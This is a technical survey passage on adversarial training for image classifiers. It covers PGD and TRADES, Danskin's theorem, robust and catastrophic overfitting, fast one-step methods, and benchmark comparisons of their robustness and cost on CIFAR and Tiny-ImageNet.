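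Classifiers that label an image by its distance to stored examples, called prototypes, can take much less computation to certify because the safe distance can have a closed formula. Khan and colleagues report that such a formula certified an entire test set in roughly the time that randomised smoothing takes for one CIFAR-10 image. They also cite a prototype classifier with a certified accuracy of 40.5% on CIFAR-10 when changes to an image are limited by a measure of perceived difference. Attacks under the same measure reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to 9.8%. A stronger attack could not reverse that ranking, because 40.5% is a lower bound on the prototype classifier's accuracy under attack and 9.8% is an upper bound on the ResNet-50's.

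Certificates still depend on correct software. Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no current defence combines proofs with practical robustness and also scales to large deployed models. Most claims about the robustness of large models therefore still rely on testing with attacks.

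## Training a model on white-box attacks

Of the defences that Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated, only those based on adversarial training held up. In adversarial training, developers attack a model as it learns and train it on the resulting adversarial examples.

### The objective and one update

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

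min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. One update on a batch of images has four steps:

1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to each image.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and take K steps of PGD to raise the loss.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and compute the parameter gradient of their loss, using the original labels.
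4. Change the parameters to lower that loss, and discard the altered images.

Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST. They didn't restart the attack within an update, because each image gets a new random start in the next epoch anyway.

The earlier logistic regression example shows what one training update does. With weights (2, −1) and ε = 0.25, FGSM moved the input from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.25, 0.65) and lowered the score to −0.15. Training on the altered input with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to about (2.13, −0.65). The lowest score within the budget is now 0.11, so no allowed perturbation fools the model on this input. Training on the original input would give weights of about (2.18, −0.86) and a lowest score of −0.01, so FGSM would still succeed.

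### What Danskin's theorem justifies

The third step treats the altered image as a constant, although the attack computed it from the parameters. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this is correct. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss within the budget. If the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is continuous, and only one perturbation δ* reaches the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed.

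Training doesn't have to differentiate through the K attack steps. A tiny change in θ either leaves δ* where it is or moves it in a direction in which the loss is flat, so the movement of δ* has no first-order effect on the loss.

Neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly. ReLUs make the loss non-differentiable at some points, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land on one. PGD may also find a local maximum that isn't the highest one. They argue that the theorem still applies within a smaller region where PGD's result is the maximum, so the update makes progress against at least that example. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor solution to the inner problem can give a useless update direction.

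The more serious problem is that several perturbations can tie for the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that the gradient at any of them gives an update that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Cevher, a coauthor, gives a simple counterexample in the slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Suppose the loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0, where every δ ties. If the attack returns δ = 1 there, the gradient is 1 and the update makes θ negative. This raises the worst-case loss, because the attacker can switch to δ = −1.

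Mądry and colleagues' restarts showed that near-ties are common on real networks. Latorre and colleagues proposed a better-founded update direction, which improved robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10. However, they found that PGD training did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and they say current theory can't explain why. The case for the standard procedure is therefore mainly empirical. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

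### Why each update needs a new attack

A perturbation that fools the current model may be harmless a few updates later, when the model has a different weakness. Suppose a linear model with weights (1, −1) has to give a positive score to the input (0.4, 0.1), and ε is 0.25. The worst perturbation moves the input to (0.15, 0.35), where the score is −0.2. If the developer keeps training on this same point, every update adds a multiple of (0.15, 0.35) to the weights. When they reach (2.8, 3.2), the point's score is 1.54. But the second weight is now positive, so an attacker would lower the second input instead of raising it, which gives (0.15, −0.15) and a score of −0.06. If the developer had computed a new attack at each update, training would have switched to this second point as soon as the second weight became positive.

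Random noise rarely comes close to the worst perturbation, and the MNIST networks described earlier gained almost no robustness from training on it. Training on newly generated perturbations also fails if the attack that generates them is too weak. Mądry and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network in three ways and tested each version against perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
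|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained with FGSM did better on FGSM examples than on ordinary images, but it had no robustness to PGD. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explain in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that training can lower the loss on one-step examples either by making the network robust or by bending the loss surface near each image so that a single gradient step produces a weak perturbation.

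An ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks had an error rate of 26.6% under a one-step attack with perturbation size 16/256, compared with 69.6% for an undefended network. Adding a small random step before the gradient step raised the trained network's error rate to 64.8%. Perturbations computed on the trained network also fooled other networks less often than those computed on undefended models, which suggests that training had weakened the attack itself.

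A loss that strengthens a test can be a poor choice for training. Gowal and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on attacks that used cross-entropy and another on attacks that used the margin (*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, 2020). Under 40 steps of PGD on the margin, the margin-trained network looked slightly better, with 54.72% robust accuracy against 53.87%. Under a stronger combination of attacks that included AutoAttack, its robust accuracy fell to 48.79%, while the other network's fell to 50.80%. Gowal and colleagues interpret the larger drop as gradient masking.

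### Perturbations from other models

To keep the model from weakening its own training attack, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the perturbations from other networks. In their method, ensemble adversarial training, half the images in each batch are adversarial examples, computed on either the current model or one of several fixed, pretrained networks. The developer can save computation by computing the fixed networks' perturbations once and reusing them.

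The table shows error rates on ImageNet for an Inception ResNet v2 at a perturbation size of 16/256. The last column gives the highest error rate among 20 attacks computed on networks not used in training.

| Training | No attack | One-step white-box | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| One-step examples from the model itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
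| Ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The ensemble substantially reduced errors from transfer attacks but slightly increased errors under the one-step white-box attack. It gave no real protection against stronger white-box attacks. Error rates under multi-step attacks and the attack with a random first step were similar to those of networks trained only on one-step examples.

PGD training protects against both white-box and transfer attacks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 50.0% accuracy under a 7-step white-box attack, 64.2% on adversarial examples from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on those from a copy trained without adversarial examples. A developer who expects only transfer attacks could reasonably train on examples from fixed source models, but white-box robustness requires training on multi-step attacks against the model's current parameters.

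### What the attack steps cost

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, and so does the parameter update. The usual estimate is therefore that adversarial training with K attack steps takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. This is right if the code computes parameter gradients during the attack and then throws them away. If it skips them, an attack step costs about two forward passes and the update about three, so the ratio is

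(2K + 3) / 3.

| Attack steps | K + 1 | (2K + 3) / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.7 |
| 40 | 41 | 27.7 |

The saving in time is smaller. At the speeds Bhatia and Dangel measured for ResNet-101, ten attack steps and one update would take 9.2 times as long as an ordinary update.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 200 epochs with ten attack steps per image take the equivalent of 230 million forward passes, compared with 30 million for ordinary training. The larger figure is about five times what AutoAttack needs to test a model that withstands it on half the test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, ran such experiments on one consumer graphics card, or two for wider networks. Gowal and colleagues report about five hours per run for two of their larger networks on their own computing setup.

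ImageNet was much harder in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues used 50 machines and trained Inception v3 for 280 epochs, although their attacks took only one step and altered only half of each batch. By the count above, this takes about 1.3 times as much computation per epoch as ordinary training. Ten PGD steps on every image would have taken nearly six times that amount. Earlier attempts to make ImageNet networks robust to white-box attacks had failed, but by 2020 Rice and colleagues could download PGD-trained ones. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a one-step method that takes about a tenth as much computation as multi-step training.

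### The original results and later measurements

Other researchers have since obtained higher robust accuracy with Mądry and colleagues' method, even under stronger attacks. The original CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under PGD. Gowal and colleagues' version reached 50.80% under their combined attacks, and *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) reports 51.63% under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. Both teams trained new networks, so their results show that the method works better with a different architecture and training schedule, not that the original network was more robust than it seemed.

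Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network has held up well against later attacks, partly because of its first layer. Only 3 of that layer's 32 filters were active, and each set pixels below a threshold to zero. The digits are almost entirely black and white, so such thresholds remove most small changes. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding every pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training, though Mądry and colleagues failed when they tried to build the learned features in by hand. Photographs can't be simplified like this, so the MNIST result is a poor guide to what adversarial training can achieve on them.

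The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks on PGD examples, the networks gave every image the same label, even though networks of the same size classified images accurately after ordinary training.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice and colleagues found that continuing adversarial training for too long can make a model worse on new images, which usually doesn't happen with ordinary training. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100. It then declined, even though the loss on adversarial versions of the training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. It differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step ones.

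| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train a published network, and its accuracy varied widely over the last epochs. The effect also appeared with ℓ2 attacks, smoother learning-rate schedules and networks of every width tested.

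The simplest remedy is to keep the parameters from the best epoch. Choosing that epoch by test accuracy would slightly inflate the result, so Rice and colleagues chose it by accuracy on 1,000 attacked images held out from the training set. On a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the epoch that was best on the test set. Penalties on large weights and two common ways of altering training images all did worse when training ran to the end. Attacking the 1,000 images with ten PGD steps takes less than 2% as much computation as the training epoch. Stopping soon after the peak also avoids nearly half the run. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) still uses this method.

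Cevher reports that robust overfitting disappears if the training attack tries every wrong class separately and keeps the perturbation that raises a wrong logit furthest above the true one. However, his learning curves use only 20-step PGD, and PGD overestimated the robustness of Gowal and colleagues' margin-trained networks. Training this way on CIFAR-10, with ten steps for each of the nine wrong classes, would also take about 61 times as much computation as ordinary training.

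### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the errors under attack into two groups:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of images that the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary. Reducing one can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues describe inputs on a line, divided into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push every input into the next strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

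Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( f(x), f(x + δ) ).

Here f gives the class probabilities, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much they change under attack. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images. The second rewards stable answers, correct or not, and so pushes the decision boundary away from the data. A larger β puts more weight on stability. Because each update trains on both the original and attacked versions of each image, training with ten attack steps takes at least 8.7 times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with 7.7 times for PGD training.

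Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with their method, TRADES, about ten points higher than the defences that Athalye and colleagues had tested. Most of this advantage depended on when training stopped. Rice and colleagues found that PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the same type of attack, and that TRADES fell to 49.4% if training ran to the end.

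A smaller difference remains under stronger attacks. Gowal and colleagues stopped both methods early and found nearly equal accuracy under 40-step PGD, with 53.87% for PGD training and 53.85% for TRADES. Under their combined attacks, accuracy was 50.80% for PGD training and 51.91% for TRADES. TRADES had 3.2 points less boundary error than PGD training but 2.1 points more natural error. PGD training also reached 51.81% when they raised the perturbation budget used in training from 8/255 to 9.6/255, so a developer can get most of the benefit of TRADES without changing the loss.

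The ranking of TRADES and PGD training can also change with the image augmentation used. Sournac and colleagues measured 52.92% for TRADES and 51.63% for PGD training with standard augmentation, but with AugMix, TRADES averaged 47.71% and PGD training 52.17%. The TRADES results with AugMix varied so much between the three runs that at least one had probably gone badly wrong.

The loss of ordinary accuracy may be partly avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that changing the strength of the perturbations on training images near the decision boundary hardly affected robustness. Some of the training attacks may therefore be stronger than necessary.

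### Averaging the weights

Gowal and colleagues also kept a running average of the parameters during training. After each update, they calculated

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ,

and they tested the averaged parameters θ′ instead of the latest ones. With τ = 0.995, the average mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. It needs memory for a second copy of the parameters but no extra forward or backward passes.

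Averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points, slightly more than switching to TRADES did. Robust accuracy also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so choosing the exact epoch mattered less. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) proposes that averaging works better when there is less robust overfitting, so it would complement early stopping. Combining averaging with TRADES, a smoother activation function and a much larger network gave 57.20% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

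### Threats that remain

Even at the budget used in training, an attacker can fool these CIFAR-10 models on more than 40% of images. Letting a model decline to answer when it is unsure helps only to a limited extent. Sournac and colleagues tested TRADES combined with adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the parameters during training. Under AutoAttack, this model could classify only 26% of images while keeping its risk of error at 5%, because it was confident about many of its mistakes.

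Adversarially trained models are also vulnerable to attacks with larger perturbation budgets than those used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded that.

Training against one norm doesn't ensure robustness under another. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) claims that adversarial training gives robustness only for the norm used during training. When a CIFAR-10 model is trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, no pixel value changes by more than that, but an attacker with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change one value by 16 times as much. Mądry and colleagues reported good accuracy for their MNIST network under large ℓ2 perturbations, but they tested it with PGD. The network's thresholds give a zero gradient for every pixel below them, so PGD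 may have missed errors that a query attack would find.

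## Reducing the cost of adversarial training

With ten attack steps per image, PGD training takes about 7.7 times as much computation as ordinary training. Researchers have reduced the computation by making fuller use of each pass through the network, taking fewer attack steps, or attacking only some of the images. Any of these can weaken the training attack, and in the worst case the trained model has no robustness.

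### One backward pass for two updates

PGD training runs the network several times to attack a batch of images, then once more to update the parameters. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) use the same backward pass for both the attack and the update. The pass already carries the derivative of the loss back to the first layer, so also computing the input gradient takes little extra work.

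Each pass then gives only one attack step, so Free training repeats every batch m times before moving on. Each repeat works as follows:

1. Run the altered images forward, then compute the parameter gradient and the input gradient in one backward pass.
2. Update the parameters.
3. Move every pixel value by ε along the sign of the input gradient, and clip the result to the budget.

The developer divides the number of epochs by m, so the whole run takes about as long as ordinary training. However, the model sees each batch m times in a row instead of at intervals, and every perturbation is one parameter update out of date. The perturbations also carry over to the next batch, so they start from values computed for unrelated images.

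Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at 8/255 with 20 steps of PGD and 10 restarts.

| Training | No attack | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 min |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.41% | 816 min |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 min |

With eight repeats, Free training matched PGD training in about a seventh of the time. It did worse on ImageNet at 4/255, where a ResNet-50 kept 31.8% accuracy after Free training and 36.3% after training with two PGD steps, which took 3.5 times as long. Free training brought the larger ResNet-152 within 0.3 points of the PGD-trained ResNet-50, but the larger network takes about 2.4 times as long to train, which cuts the time saved from 71% to about 30%. Researchers still use the method, for example to train the robust models in *Defense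 That Attacks* (2025).

### Repeating only the first layer

A perturbation affects a network's later layers only through the first layer's output. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this to take several attack steps for each full pass. Let p be the derivative of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. The input gradient is p multiplied by the derivative of the first layer, and nearly all the computation goes into finding p.

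"You Only Propagate Once" introduces YOPO-m-n, which uses a full forward and backward pass to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. It holds that gradient fixed for n attack steps, recomputing only the first layer's part of the input gradient at each step, and repeats this m times per batch. YOPO-5-3, for instance, takes 15 attack steps with five full passes. It updates the parameters with the sum of the parameter gradients from those passes, whereas PGD training uses only the gradient from its last pass.

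The drawback is that p goes out of date as the image changes. The extra steps may also add less than you would expect from their number. If the first layer is purely linear, its derivative is constant, so all n steps point the same way and amount to one step n times as long.

On a wide CIFAR-10 network, YOPO-5-3 reached 47.98% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD after 476 minutes of training. Training with ten PGD steps reached 47.04% in 2,713 minutes, and Free training with m = 8 reached 47.00% in 667 minutes. YOPO-3-5 took only 299 minutes but fell to 43.04%. Shafahi and colleagues later matched the YOPO-5-3 result with ten repeats and the same batch size, so the two methods seem about equally effective. Zhang and colleagues point out that Free training is essentially YOPO with n = 1, except that YOPO updates the parameters only after it has finished with the batch.

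### One step from a random start

FGSM training needs only one attack step per update, but Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had no robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter's *Fast is better than free* (2020) found that a random start can fix this. They add uniform noise between −ε and ε to each image, take one gradient step of size α, and clip the total perturbation to the same range. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

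| Training | No attack | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 min |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

In Wong and colleagues' own results, their method is 4.6 points behind PGD training, though they describe it as just as effective. Their comparison with earlier work, 6 minutes against 80 hours, also overstates how much time the single step saves. They trained every network in the table with 16-bit arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs few epochs. With these, even seven-step PGD training took little more than an hour. Going from seven steps to one made training about 5.7 times faster.

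### Catastrophic overfitting

The two failures in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, which can happen within a single epoch. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked a CIFAR-10 network during plain FGSM training. Around epoch 23, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who monitored only FGSM accuracy would have thought the model had improved. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% higher than the FGSM loss.

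The main cause is that the loss curves within the budget. As in the earlier example with a bend at a = 0.4, a full FGSM step can then skip past the errors, and training on its endpoint does nothing to remove them. Increasing the curvature can even lower the training loss, as Tramèr and colleagues had pointed out.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the curvature by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η away, within the budget:

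E[ cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ].

This gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. It dropped sharply in the same epoch as the PGD accuracy did. Catastrophic overfitting doesn't require a deep network. It also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, where one filter was enough to make the loss strongly curved.

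Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts work by exposing the model to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by modifying PGD training so that every input value changed by exactly +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so training didn't require perturbations from the interior of the allowed region.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. For an image with d values, the average squared length is

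d · ( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) ).

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this corresponds to a change of about 7/255 per value. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should then work equally well, and with early stopping it reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for a random start and 36.35% for a full step of 8/255. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also found no catastrophic overfitting with steps of 4/255.

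Shorter steps delay the problem to larger perturbation budgets but don't prevent it. Plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255, and adding random starts extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 the network trained with random starts had 0% robust accuracy. Early stopping preserves some robustness. At 16/255 it gave 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for training with ten PGD steps.

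### GradAlign, N-FGSM and NuAT

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign keeps the full FGSM step and adds a penalty to the training loss when gradient alignment falls. The penalty keeps the loss closer to linear around each input, so one-step training continues to work at larger perturbation budgets. It adds substantial computation because it needs a second input gradient and the parameter update must differentiate through a gradient.

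N-FGSM adds noise from a range wider than the perturbation budget, adjusts the step size to match, and doesn't clip the result. It needs no extra passes. Its training perturbations can be longer than those of plain FGSM, yet it usually avoids catastrophic overfitting, so perturbation length alone can't explain the overfitting.

NuAT penalises changes in the network's outputs when its inputs are perturbed. It measures these changes across a whole batch at once using the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

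### A comparison under common settings

The original papers on these methods used different networks, schedules and attacks. In *FastAT Benchmark* (April 2026), Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty fast methods in one codebase. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with a batch size of 128 and no extra data. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack on held-out images. They don't state the perturbation budget, but their results are roughly in line with published ones at 8/255. The table shows CIFAR-10 averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations for AutoAttack.

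| Method | No attack | AutoAttack | Training time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s | 1.39 GB |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 s | 1.90 GB |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 s | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 s | 2.54 GB |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 s | 2.01 GB |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 s | 1.39 GB |
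| Free | 75.20% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 s | 1.40 GB |
| Random start | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 s | 1.39 GB |

LIET is a one-step method that removes label information during training, and FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations stored in earlier epochs. NuAT came within 0.4 points of PGD training and took 42% of the time. N-FGSM was 2.7 points behind but took 28% of the time. GradAlign took nearly three times as long as N-FGSM and was no more robust, allowing for variation between seeds.

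Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but none surpasses it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 when PGD training uses weight averaging. Without averaging, PGD training reached only 44.33% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao say they used averaging for every method, yet they list PGD training both with and without it. The version with averaging is the fairer comparison.

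Averages can also hide failed runs. ELLE, another method that penalises curvature, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce these figures. By the same reasoning, the failed run would still have scored about 37% under 50 steps of PGD, a severe case of gradient masking. A developer who uses an unstable method may therefore need to train several models and test each with more than PGD, which uses up some of the time saved. Plain FGSM training kept 37.28%, presumably because Pan and Yao saved a checkpoint from before the collapse.

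The ranking changed on harder datasets. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and larger images than CIFAR.

| Method | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Time | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 7,015 s | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 28,573 s | 4.56 GB |
| NuAT | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 3,092 s | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 15,309 s | 6.58 GB |
| LIET | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 2,344 s | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 11,463 s | 4.61 GB |
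| FGSM-PGI | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 2,657 s | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 11,200 s | 18.57 GB |
| GradAlign | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 5,613 s | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 35,944 s | 6.76 GB |
| N-FGSM | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 2,063 s | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 8,163 s | 4.56 GB |
| Free | 21.76 ± 0.25% | 1,981 s | 13.51 ± 0.12% | 8,293 s | 4.57 GB |

NuAT, the best of the fast methods on CIFAR-10, had about half the robust accuracy of PGD training on both of these datasets. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.39 points. The common settings may not suit NuAT, but a developer who chose it for its CIFAR-10 results would have been badly misled. N-FGSM did better. On Tiny-ImageNet, it scored one point below PGD training and took 29% as long.

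LIET, which Pan and Yao helped develop, was slightly ahead of PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet, but by less than the variation between PGD runs. GradAlign took longer than PGD training on that dataset. FGSM-PGI needed about four times as much memory as N-FGSM because it stores perturbations for the training images.

### Attacking only some of the images

A developer can also keep the multi-step attack and apply it to fewer images. In December 2025, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attacked a quarter of each batch and trained on the other images unaltered. They favoured images with margins close to zero, choosing each with a probability proportional to

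1 / ( |margin| + a small constant ).

Another method was to choose images whose parameter gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the batch average. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with margin selection kept 40.25% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, compared with 38.02% for the network trained by attacking every image. Gradient matching gave 32.19%, little better than the 30.23% from attacking a random quarter of the images.

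Attacking every image for ten steps and then updating the parameters takes the equivalent of 23 forward passes per image, by the earlier count. Margin selection should take about 10, including the pass that measures the margins. Measured training time fell by much less, from 255.62 minutes to 198.53, or 22%, although Ye and colleagues call this nearly a twofold reduction.

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, published in October 2026, object that an image can have a large margin and still lie close to a point where the network's output changes sharply. Their method, AGAT, makes a second version x′ of each image by flipping, shifting, distorting or partly erasing it, and then calculates

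‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ / ( ‖x − x′‖₂ + a small constant ),

where f gives the logits. It attacks the 20% or 30% of images with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10, attacking 20% gave 38.49% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, compared with 36.09% for attacking every image. Margin selection gave 31.92% and random selection 31.95%, so the advantage that Ye and colleagues had found for margins disappeared.

The time savings are hard to determine. AGAT took 16.13 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 15.95 on CIFAR-100, while full PGD training, which attacks every image, took 18.73 and 36.63. Full PGD training should have taken about as long on both datasets, since they have the same number of images of the same size and the networks are nearly identical. Margin selection took about 100 minutes on CIFAR-10, probably because the code was inefficient, since measuring margins takes only one forward pass.

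Neither study reports AutoAttack results, and full PGD training gave low robustness in both. Their PGD-trained networks had 36% to 38% accuracy under PGD, while Pan and Yao's had 46.31% under a 50-step attack, even without weight averaging. Asante and colleagues' ordinary network reached only 83.46% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which suggests short training runs. Selection may help most when training is short, and these results don't show that it would match a well-trained PGD model.

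### A stricter loss for the same attack

You and Lee keep the attack and change the loss that the parameter update lowers. If f(x) is the list of logits, their quadratic upper bound is

L(f(x)) + [f(x + δ) − f(x)]ᵀ ∇L(f(x)) + ¼ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂²,

where the gradient is with respect to the logits. The cross-entropy of the altered image can't exceed this value. For the cat picture in the first section, the logits changed from (4, 2, −1) to (2.5, 3, −1) and the loss rose to 0.99. The bound is 0.13 + 0.31 + 0.81 = 1.25. The last term penalises every large change in the logits, even one that does little harm to this particular prediction, and so makes the network smoother.

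The bound holds only for the perturbation the attack found, which may not be the worst one. You and Lee tested it with several training methods on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 8/255.

| Training method | AutoAttack, usual loss | AutoAttack, upper bound | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 47.00% | 0.58 → 0.70 h |
| GradAlign | 45.75% | 47.33% | 3.02 → 3.27 h |
| Free | 41.38% | 42.82% | 0.30 → 0.56 h |
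| Random start | 43.34% | 38.48% | 0.86 → 1.16 h |
| PGD, 10 steps | 48.33% | 49.91% | 2.34 → 2.64 h |

Adding the bound to N-FGSM closed more than half of the gap to ordinary PGD training. It lengthened training by seven minutes and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.45 points. Adding it to Free training nearly doubled the training time and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by three points. The bound made random-start training worse, which You and Lee attribute to the poor perturbations that this method generates.

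### Training without input gradients

All the methods so far compute at least one input gradient per attacked image. In August 2026, Tiana Johnson and Donsub Rim showed in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* that a network can gain some robustness without computing any input gradients.

They start from a fact about ReLUs. For a given list of activations z, there is a unit vector v for which

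ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ) z,

where I is the identity matrix. If z is (3, −4), for example, v is (0, −1) and the result is (3, 0). (The related matrix I − 2vvᵀ is called a Householder reflection, and it turns z into its absolute values.) Replacing every ReLU with its matrix and multiplying out the layers splits the network into a part that is the same for every input and a correction that depends on the input. The correction responds to only a few input directions, at most one per ReLU layer. In their MNIST network there were seven, out of 784 possible dimensions.

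One training method takes the change that each ReLU layer makes, ReLU(z) − z, and passes it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out. This gives a change in the logits, φ. The method adds a random multiple of φ to the network's logits and penalises any difference between the resulting prediction and the original one. It needs extra forward computation, but the only backward pass is the one that updates the parameters.

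An epoch of Johnson and Rim's training took 12.7 seconds. An epoch of PGD training took 7.8 seconds with one attack step and 110.5 seconds with 40, which is 8.7 times as long as theirs. Their epoch took as long as one of PGD training would with about 2.8 steps. They also trained from 25 random initialisations and kept the network with the best validation accuracy, and the time per epoch doesn't account for these repeated runs.

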